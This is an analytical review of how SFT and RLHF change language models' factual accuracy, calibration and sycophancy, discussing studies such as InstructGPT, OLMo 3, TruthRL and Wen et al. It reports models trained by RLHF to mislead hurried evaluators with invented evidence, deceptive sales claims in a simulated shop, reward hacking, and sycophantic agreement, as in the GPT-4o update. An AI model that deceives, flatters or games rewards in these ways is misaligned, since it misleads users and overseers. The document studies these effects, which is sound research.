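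This result weakens the claim that truthful models require reinforcement learning, but labeling the data took a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to label one dataset of short questions, and a developer would have to repeat the work for every new base model. Long answers are harder to label because a single answer can mix known and unknown claims.

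## What RLHF does to factual accuracy

SFT trains a model on answers that people or other models wrote. RLHF scores the model's own answers, so it can in principle discourage the model's mistakes, but only if the people or programs that assign the scores detect them. InstructGPT, the best-documented early case, became more accurate on one measure after RLHF and less accurate on another.

### InstructGPT's divided result

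OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 web page announcing InstructGPT, gives results for each stage of training, combined across model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

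The hallucination rate measures faithfulness as the share of answers in which labelers found invented information on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a supplied article. SFT lowered this rate by 33.6 percentage points and RLHF raised it by 9.4. On TruthfulQA, SFT made little difference and RLHF doubled the score.

The InstructGPT paper's summary of results (Ouyang et al.) obscures this pattern by leaving out the SFT model. It reports that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Someone who read only those two numbers might think that RLHF had halved the hallucination rate, when SFT had cut it by four-fifths and RLHF had then reversed part of that reduction.

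InstructGPT's rate is 21% in one document and 17.2% in the other, and neither document explains the difference. The paper evaluates two versions of the RLHF model, with and without the pretraining term, and the two figures may come from combining the results for these versions differently. The SFT model's rate of 7.8% is much lower than either figure.

The rise after SFT is probably not due to chance. About 377 of the 3,196 prompts in OpenAI's test set (11.8%) were closed-domain. If labelers judged one answer from each model to each of those prompts, the 9.4-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4.7 points.

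Labelers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the SFT model's 73.4% of the time, even though their instructions for this evaluation put truthfulness above helpfulness. Both results can be true because closed-domain tasks made up only about an eighth of the prompts, so RLHF could have improved the stories, advertisements and lists of ideas that customers mostly asked for while making summaries less faithful.

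### Possible causes of the rise in hallucination

One hypothesis is that RLHF made the answers longer. Most of the SFT data came from prompts that contractors wrote and answered themselves. Their answers averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer. An SFT model that wrote similarly short answers would have had few opportunities to invent anything. In a separate toxicity test, the SFT model scored low on both toxicity and continuity, which Ouyang and colleagues suspected might mean that it was writing very short or degenerate responses.

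Labelers marked a whole answer as hallucinated or not, so extra claims would raise the rate even if each claim were equally reliable. If an answer makes $n$ claims and each has an independent probability $p$ of being invented, then

$$P(\text{at least one invented claim}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For the rate to rise from 7.8% to 17.2% with $p$ unchanged, $n$ would have to grow by a factor of $\ln(0.828)/\ln(0.922)$, or about 2.3. That increase is large but not implausible. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, PPO lengthened answers by a factor of 2.3 on one dataset and by much less on two others.

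InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also started from a different SFT model than the one in the table. If that starting model hallucinated in, say, 15% of its answers, reinforcement learning would have added only about two percentage points. The mix of tasks differed too, with closed-domain tasks making up 27.4% of the SFT training prompts but 19.4% of the reward model's training prompts.

The reward may also have favoured invented details. Labelers put helpfulness first when ranking the training answers, and a detailed summary can seem more helpful than a sparse one if the reader doesn't check every detail against the article. Counting the claims in answers from the true starting checkpoint and from InstructGPT would help separate these explanations. If the share of invented claims were the same in both, length would be the main cause.

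SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test with questions about a passage, provides some further evidence. OpenAI's prompt told the model to reply "Not in background" if the passage didn't contain enough information, and the score measures how closely the model's words match a reference answer. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest SFT model scored 65.9 and the PPO model without the pretraining term scored 52.0. InstructGPT, which was trained with that term, scored 69.9, about the same as GPT-3. The drop under plain PPO could mean that the model used the passage less carefully, but a wordier answer would also score lower, so this test has the same ambiguity about length.

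### The improvement on TruthfulQA

The InstructGPT paper breaks the TruthfulQA results down further. It gives the share of answers that were truthful and the share that were both truthful and informative, as judged by models trained for the purpose. The standard prompt contained six worked questions and answers, which reduces the risk that GPT-3 failed simply because it misread the task. A second prompt added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. These are the results for the largest models:

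| Model | Truthful, standard prompt | Truthful and informative, standard prompt | Truthful, told to decline if unsure | Truthful and informative, told to decline if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| PPO without pretraining term | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With the standard prompt, SFT nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, but almost all the additional truthful answers were uninformative. After RLHF, nearly every truthful answer was also informative. On this benchmark, RLHF made the largest model both more accurate and more helpful, and judging the SFT model by truthfulness alone would have overrated it.

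The model probably didn't learn many new facts during this training. OpenAI describes the procedure as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining. GPT-3 had presumably read both the popular myths and their corrections. Labelers can recognize many popular myths as false, so their rankings could have taught the model to give the correction. A wrong date of birth would have been much harder for them to spot, so this gain may not extend to obscure facts.

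The gain also depended on parts of training unrelated to human feedback. At the smallest size, 52.4% of the plain PPO model's answers were truthful and informative with the standard prompt, compared with 28.5% of InstructGPT's and 26.7% of the SFT model's. InstructGPT's pretraining term had removed nearly all the improvement. In human evaluations, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

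The instruction to decline unexpectedly raised the largest InstructGPT model's rate of false answers from 29% to 39%, while it lowered the plain PPO model's rate from 25% to 6%. Ouyang and colleagues write that their PPO models respond to this instruction by being truthful and uninformative, but in these automatic scores that description fits the plain PPO model much better than the largest InstructGPT model.

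Other studies have not consistently found that post-training raises TruthfulQA scores. Li and colleagues used smaller models and different preference data, and reported that scores fell, mostly because of SFT.

### Why a penalty for wrong answers could reduce guessing

Goldberg argued that reinforcement learning avoids the main difficulty of teaching a model by example to decline questions, which is finding out what the model knows. The model answers and then receives a score, so the developer only needs to know whether the answer was right. If the model often gets a certain kind of question wrong and loses points each time, training makes it more likely to decline such questions.

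Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold $q$, which depends on the rewards. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, $q$ is 50%.

The objection is that ordinary preference data contains no such penalty, because labelers compare answers without necessarily knowing which are correct. Suppose they catch a share $c$ of wrong answers and give those a reward of −1, but reward the errors they miss like correct answers, with 1. A wrong answer then earns $1-2c$ on average. If declining still earns 0, the threshold becomes

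$$q > \frac{2c-1}{2c}$$

If labelers catch every error, their preferences favor guessing only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold falls to 33% if they catch three-quarters of errors, and if they catch half or fewer, their preferences always favor guessing. In Hosking and colleagues' study, when answers were written in an ordinary tone, crowdworkers marked factual errors in only about a fifth as many of them as the researchers did. Preferences from labelers who miss that many errors would teach a model to guess.

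Despite this objection, preference data can include a useful penalty for wrong answers. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the model learned to hedge. A developer can also construct pairs in which declining to answer is preferred to a wrong answer. But in ordinary preference data nobody sets the size of the penalty, which depends on how many errors the labelers notice.

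### Calibration before and after post-training

A model that declines at the right times needs some internal measure of how likely it is to be right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) suggested that post-training damages this measure. The company tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU and used the probabilities the model assigned to the options as its confidence. It then grouped the answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

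$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ the total. The error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it, so the typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew from under one percentage point to about seven. The report compares only the base model with the finished one, which means the increase could have come from SFT, RLHF or both.

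The mathematics of RLHF gives a reason to expect some loss of calibration. Without the pretraining term, the model that maximises the reward minus the drift penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A model might put a painter's year of birth at 1896 with 40% probability, 1898 with 35% and 1901 with 25%. If the reward model scores 1896 0.05 points above the other answers, it predicts that labelers would choose that answer only 51% of the time. But with InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the odds of answering 1896 grow at the optimum by a factor of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. Its probability rises to 89%, so the model becomes much more certain without learning anything about the painter. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction.

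A reward for correct answers can have a similar effect. If the original probabilities were well calibrated, a model that sampled the three years with those probabilities would be right about 35% of the time on such questions, while one that always gave the most likely year would be right 40% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of 1896 towards 100%. Accuracy improves by about five percentage points, but the model's output probabilities no longer show how uncertain the answer is.

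After RLHF, a model's probabilities may still carry information about whether its answers are correct, but in a distorted form. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that an RLHF model from Anthropic looked badly calibrated at the normal temperature. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads out the probabilities without retraining the model, largely corrected the problem.

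More recent work measures the confidence that a model states in words. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards harmed calibration. They then trained models to give a confidence $p$ with each answer and used the reward

$$R = k - (p-k)^2$$

where $k$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers 1896 and states 40% confidence earns 0.16 on average, while stating 90% would earn −0.09. The best strategy is to give the likeliest answer with an honest confidence. This training improved calibration without reducing accuracy. It is a checked reward, however, and shows what reinforcement learning can do when somebody knows the right answers, which is often untrue of the data used in RLHF.

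### Accuracy at three stages of OLMo 3

OLMo 3 Instruct provides newer evidence than InstructGPT. *Stick to What You Know* compares the model's 7-billion-parameter checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, using the same two tests as for Qwen 3 4B. DPO learns from preferences but isn't RLHF, and RLVR uses checked answers. The numbers of unsupported claims are again calculated from the published shares and rounded.

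| Test | Checkpoint | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallucinations | SFT | 7 | 6,939 | 2,000 | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| WildHallucinations | DPO | 25 | 7,566 | 2,300 | 76.6% | 76.5% |
| WildHallucinations | RLVR | 29 | 7,235 | 2,000 | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Biographies | SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Biographies | DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7% | 66.3% |
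| Biographies | RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8% | 72.4% |

WildHallucinations shows accuracy more clearly because all three checkpoints answered most of the prompts. After DPO, the model made about 11% more claims, and a slightly smaller share of them was supported. RLVR then cut unsupported claims back to about 2,000 but kept some of the extra supported ones. From SFT to the final model, the share of supported claims rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

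More than half of the FActScore gain on biographies comes from refusals, which again count as fully supported. The score more than doubled, rising 38 points over DPO and RLVR, but the DPO model refused 40% of the requests. Without the refusals, the scores are about 34% after SFT, 44% after DPO and 49% after RLVR, a rise of less than 16 points.

Even the remaining gain doesn't prove that the model recalls facts better. The SFT model's biographies averaged about 9 supported claims and 21 unsupported ones, and the DPO model's averaged 17 and 21. If the DPO model refused mostly when the person was obscure, the people it did write about would have been easier subjects. Comparing the checkpoints only on people all three wrote about would remove this difference.

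The change in refusals is still valuable to users. The DPO model gave more true facts in total than the SFT model and about 4,300 fewer unsupported ones. Someone who asked the DPO model about one of the 200 people it refused to write about got no biography, but the SFT model would probably have given them an unreliable one. The experiment doesn't include helpfulness ratings, so it can't show whether users would agree.

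It also can't separate the effects of the training methods from those of their data. Preference pairs that favour refusing questions about obscure people would teach refusal under DPO, and could do the same under RLHF. Careful SFT data had a comparable effect. When the researchers trained the OLMo 3 base model on Recall Rewrite data, 82.7% of its claims on WildHallucinations were supported, more than for any of the three official checkpoints, and it gave 6,730 supported claims. On biographies it refused less often than the final official model, but a smaller share of its claims (47.3%) were supported.

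### Rewarding correct answers and honest refusals

*TruthRL*'s three-valued reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one) is a more direct test of whether a penalty reduces guessing, because it depends on checking each answer. Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

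Training makes responses with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose that in four attempts at a question, the model is right once, declines once and is wrong twice. The rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25, so declining scores above average and becomes more probable. If the model is instead right twice, declines once and is wrong once, the mean is 0.25 and declining becomes less probable. Training with this reward therefore makes declining more probable only on questions that the model gets wrong more often than right.

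With the two-valued reward, which gives −1 for declining as well, refusals almost disappeared soon after training began.

The comparison also included models trained with SFT and with preference-based methods. All started from assistants that had already been post-trained, so the results measure the effect of additional training. The table shows averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first answering from memory and then with retrieved documents.

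| Further training | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| RLKF | 24.9% | 34.7% | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| Two-valued checked reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
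| Three-valued checked reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

RLKF, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, is a preference-based method whose training data favours refusing questions outside the model's knowledge.

When the model answered from memory, RLHF reduced the share of right answers by 11 points and slightly increased the share of wrong ones. RLHF reduced errors from 44.5% to 35.3% on CRAG, one of the four question sets, but increased them on the other three. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, hardly changed when answering from memory. With documents available, RLHF modestly improved both models. With InstructGPT, however, RLHF seemed to make answers based on a supplied text less faithful, so neither pattern is a general rule.

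RLKF made far fewer errors than ordinary RLHF, which confirms that preference data designed to discourage guessing can do so. Training with the three-valued checked reward did better still. Compared with no further training, it led to 33 fewer wrong answers and about one fewer right answer per hundred questions answered from memory.

The most informative comparison is with SFT on "I don't know" labels, since that takes fewer resources to teach a model to decline. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to every training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if all of them were wrong. When Qwen2.5 answered from memory, its error rate was similar with this method (11.3%) and with the three-valued reward (12.9%). But the SFT model got only 9.8% of the questions right, compared with 18.6% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. On Llama, reinforcement learning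 led to fewer errors and more correct answers than SFT. SFT can teach a model to decline, but in these experiments it also made the model decline many questions it could have answered.

The three-valued reward directly optimizes the study's main score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That gives the method an advantage over ones trained for other goals, although the separate rates of right and wrong answers support the same conclusion unless errors are almost harmless. A question-answering score also doesn't show whether the model stayed as helpful at writing or giving advice. The method needs reference answers, which exist for trivia but not for most requests.

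### Rewarding accuracy in long answers

A reward based on the share of supported claims in a long answer is easy to exploit. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on such a reward learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers.

Chen and colleagues addressed this by combining the share of claims supported, the amount of detail, and the relevance of the answer in the reward. Averaged over six benchmarks of long answers, the trained model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower, and its answers were 23% more detailed. Overall helpfulness did not fall. They scored new answers as the model wrote them, whereas FLAME's DPO stage, which had also rewarded factual answers, trained on a fixed set of preference pairs.

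This result is encouraging because accuracy improved without the shorter answers or frequent refusals that accounted for much of the apparent gain in other studies. But both the reward and the benchmarks relied on automatic fact-checking. If that checking misses certain kinds of false claim, training can make those claims more common without raising the measured hallucination rate. Having people check a sample of answers from before and after training would show whether this happened.

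## Whether RLHF raises approval without raising correctness

Human raters, like automatic fact-checkers, can miss errors, and training can make those errors more common. Other raters will probably miss the same errors in the final evaluation, so a model can seem more accurate after RLHF without being right more often.

### The argument

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People who rate answers miss some of the errors.
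2. A reward model trained on their ratings learns to predict what they approve, mistakes included.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, and some of those answers win approval without being right.
4. Human approval therefore overstates accuracy, and overstates it most for the model trained to win approval.

RLHF can raise approval without raising correctness even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. True correctness is whether an answer is right, as careful experts with unlimited time would judge it. Human approval is whether a particular person, usually short of time, accepts the answer as right. Training reward is the score the model receives during training, usually from a reward model.

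Suppose an SFT model gets 60% of its answers right, and people approve of 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 66%. If RLHF raises approval of wrong answers to 60% and changes nothing else, the approval rate rises to 78%, which overstates accuracy by 18 points instead of six. The same problem arises when a judge misses more of one model's errors than another's, but here the training itself causes the difference.

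Training can also raise approval by making the model more accurate, as long as people approve of correct answers more often than wrong ones. The outcome depends on whether it is easier for the model to become accurate or convincing. If the model lacks the ability or information to answer a question correctly, training can only make its answer more convincing.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, and Singhal and colleagues' reward models strongly favoured longer answers. For the third step, Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimized a language model against a small reward model, the small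 model's scores for its answers kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

This experiment concerns the gap between training reward and a substitute for human approval. If that were the only gap, human evaluators would notice the bad answers and reject them. But they might mistake bad answers for good ones, which would be more worrying. Testing this requires human evaluators and questions with known correct answers.

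### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment on two tasks. QuALITY contains questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The researchers cut each question's options from four to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. APPS contains programming problems, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output), which averaged 34 per problem.

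The researchers started from SFT models, based on Llama 2 7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs. They then used PPO to train these models on three rewards:

- A general reward model for QuALITY learned from 38,716 preferences collected by Chatbot Arena.
- A task-specific reward model for QuALITY learned from people's judgements of answers and their supporting arguments.
- The APPS reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

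The APPS runs weren't RLHF in the strict sense, because they didn't use a reward model trained on human judgements. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

For the final evaluation, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers for QuALITY and 10 students with programming experience for APPS. The readers had the full passage but only three minutes per question, and a typical passage would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had produced an answer. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50%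 confident that it was right.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| APPS, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. This may be partly because "unsure" counted as rejecting the answer, so being unsure about a right answer was scored as a mistake.

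The last column gives the strongest evidence because it compares the models fairly, using only questions that both got wrong. Each task's sample contained roughly 100 such questions. If each answer received one verdict, the 24-point rise with the task-specific reward has a margin of error of about 13 points. The changes in approval are less certain. With 250 questions, their margin of error is about nine points, so the six-point rise could be due to chance.

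Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY for both models, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so lower effort doesn't explain the result. A few easily misled people don't explain it either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Before training, these arguments were often irrelevant, or started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read, so evaluators relied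 on running their own tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The SFT model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

The researchers also trained models directly on true correctness. These models became more correct, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less, which supports the view that the flawed rewards caused the original effect. But on QuALITY, their explanations were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, so rewarding correctness alone may produce answers that people can't use with confidence.

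### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for these experiments and found that during PPO it cut each QuALITY story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and in 86% to 88% of cases it judged that the text did not contain enough information to answer the question.

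The reward models scored each argument without seeing the story, using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. They could therefore reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct. In repeated runs of the original code, the trained models also settled on one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. The published SFT model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

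These conditions left the model few ways to become more accurate. If the model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, the model can raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly. The original result may therefore be weak evidence about the effects of RLHF when the necessary information is available.

To test this, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the language model and the general reward model. Llama 2 couldn't process such long inputs, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also asked the model to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% before PPO to 72% after it, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. (An appendix gives the rise during training as 36% to 70%.)

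Access to the story does not fully explain this reversal. In a further run, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories and again hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly mattered a great deal. But the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, even though the researchers' summary attributes it entirely to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts must also have contributed, but the researchers did not test those changes separately.

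Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking more narrowly than the approval argument requires. They looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, but approval can become misleading even if accuracy stays the same. They did not repeat the human study, and only human evaluators could show whether the models in these runs had become more convincing when wrong. They also did not retrain on APPS or with the task-specific reward model, although that model had the same gap in its inputs.

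This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the code truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit could have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read, but that remains a hypothesis.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the reward models' flaws as part of the design, because people who evaluate answers in practice also have limited information. The original paper's first author explained that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other sources of information. They add that the original paper never mentions that the story was missing from the reward models' inputs. An appendix does list those inputs without the story, but the same table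 also omits it from the language model's inputs, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

The defence has some merit, because RLHF often depends on readers who have three minutes for a 5,000-token passage and can't check everything. But those readers can still search the passage for a quotation. The reward model had no passage to search, so it was a much weaker judge than the people it was meant to imitate.

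The measurements remain valid, since evaluators did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. They show that training on a reward that can't detect errors can produce answers that also mislead people. They are much weaker evidence that RLHF would have an effect that large, or any effect, when the reward is based on adequate information.

### Agreement with users' mistakes

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong, offers a separate test of the approval argument because raters can easily recognize agreement and might reward it for its own sake. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that annotators preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. This supports the claim that preference data can favour agreement over truth, but it doesn't show that annotators usually choose the sycophantic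 answer. Wen and colleagues point out that the part of the Sharma study with human participants used a prompt that told the model to deceive the participants.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe most of the earlier evidence as observational, because it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. They worked out mathematically when training should make sycophancy more common. Suppose a user states a false belief and a share $p$ of the starting model's answers endorse it. At the theoretical optimum of RLHF, in notation adapted to match the earlier formulas, that share changes by

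$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{other}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{other}}}$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that endorse the belief and $m_{\text{other}}$ is the same average over the rest, with $r$ and $\beta$ as before.

If $m_{\text{agree}}$ is twice $m_{\text{other}}$ and the starting model endorses the belief 20% of the time, the share rises to 33%. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward bias of just 0.014 points toward every agreeing answer is enough to double $m_{\text{agree}}$. But if the starting model endorses the belief only 1% of the time, the same bias raises the share to only about 2%. So the same preference data could make one model much more sycophantic and hardly affect another that rarely endorsed the belief before training.

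Sycophancy can increase even when raters favour corrections on average. Suppose every correction has a reward of zero, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of $-\beta$ and the tenth has a reward of $3\beta$. The average reward for agreeing is lower, at $-0.6\beta$, but training still favours agreement because $m_{\text{agree}}$ is about 2.3 and $m_{\text{other}}$ is 1. The few agreeing answers with high rewards outweigh the many with low ones. Developers who compare only the average rewards of the two kinds of answer would miss this.

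Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that rewards often favoured agreement and that this predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. In some of these experiments, however, they had added the bias to the preference data. The experiments are good evidence that biased preferences cause sycophancy, but they can't show how biased any particular company's data is.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes further and argues that sycophancy is built into training on preferences, and that no amount of preference data can remove it. If the bias is consistent, more labels from the same people would indeed only measure it more precisely. But developers can also change the labels or the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty for agreement that prevents sycophancy from rising while otherwise changing the result of RLHF as little as possible. OpenAI's instruction to reward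 admissions of uncertainty also shows that labelers' guidelines can influence what a model learns. Neither remedy ensures correct answers, but both are reasons to doubt that sycophancy is unfixable.

### Approval from users

Sharma's annotators and InstructGPT's labelers judged answers for pay. Chatbot users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button have no instructions about truthfulness, usually no time set aside for checking, and often a personal stake in the answer. A paid annotator might prefer an answer that agrees with a stranger because it seems polite, but a user might prefer one that agrees with them because it is flattering or reassuring. Results from one kind of feedback may therefore not apply to the other.

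In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the general reward model was trained on the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors, who judge answers to their own prompts, but paid evaluators judged the results.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied training to maximise users' immediate satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In their simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the price. The assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it lacks it, or not told whether it does. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

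| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the model recommended the product on false or unsupported grounds in most cases where it should have told the customer that the product lacked the feature or that it didn't know. If Liang and colleagues had tested only products that had the feature, they would have found that accuracy improved by ten points.

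The researchers also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the training had made its claims less closely tied to its apparent beliefs, but had not confused it about the products. In benchmark terms, the model had become less honest as well as less truthful, so a test of its knowledge might have missed the problem.

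The experiment's design limits how far its results apply. The researchers deliberately focused on the cheapest product, where a false claim would please the customer most, and the customer could not check the claim before buying. They also used a model to classify the assistant's claims. People barely agreed with each other on the study's subtler categories, such as empty rhetoric (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.03 to 0.18). Deciding whether an assistant claimed that a product had a feature should be much easier, and the changes in the table are too large for ordinary grading errors to explain.

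Something similar happened in ChatGPT after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model, on 25 April 2025. The updated model endorsed almost anything users wrote. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update on 28 April.

According to Lambert's summary of the explanation OpenAI published in May, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward outweighed the main ones during reinforcement learning. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning will always improve whichever objective is easiest to improve, which would explain why a supplementary reward had such a large effect.

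The update had done well on offline benchmarks, which use fixed questions, and in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Expert testers reported that the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The A/B tests were very unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured users' approval, as did the new reward. If people liked flattery enough to reward it in training, they would probably like it in the test too. The benchmarks were more independent, but a fixed question can't test whether a model defers to a user's beliefs if it doesn't mention them. Only the expert testers gave a warning, and OpenAI had no numerical result from them to weigh against the favourable A/B tests and benchmarks.

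This is strong evidence that optimizing for users' approval can make a deployed model worse while standard measures improve. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF with paid annotators, which Chandna and colleagues consider different in important ways. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o became less accurate on neutral questions.

Evaluators can measure sycophancy by asking each factual question twice, once neutrally and once after the user suggests a wrong answer. Suppose an SFT model and its RLHF successor both get 70% of the neutral questions right, but after a wrong suggestion the SFT model gets 65% right and the RLHF model 50%. An ordinary benchmark would show no difference between them, although users who start with a mistaken belief would get many more wrong answers from the RLHF model.
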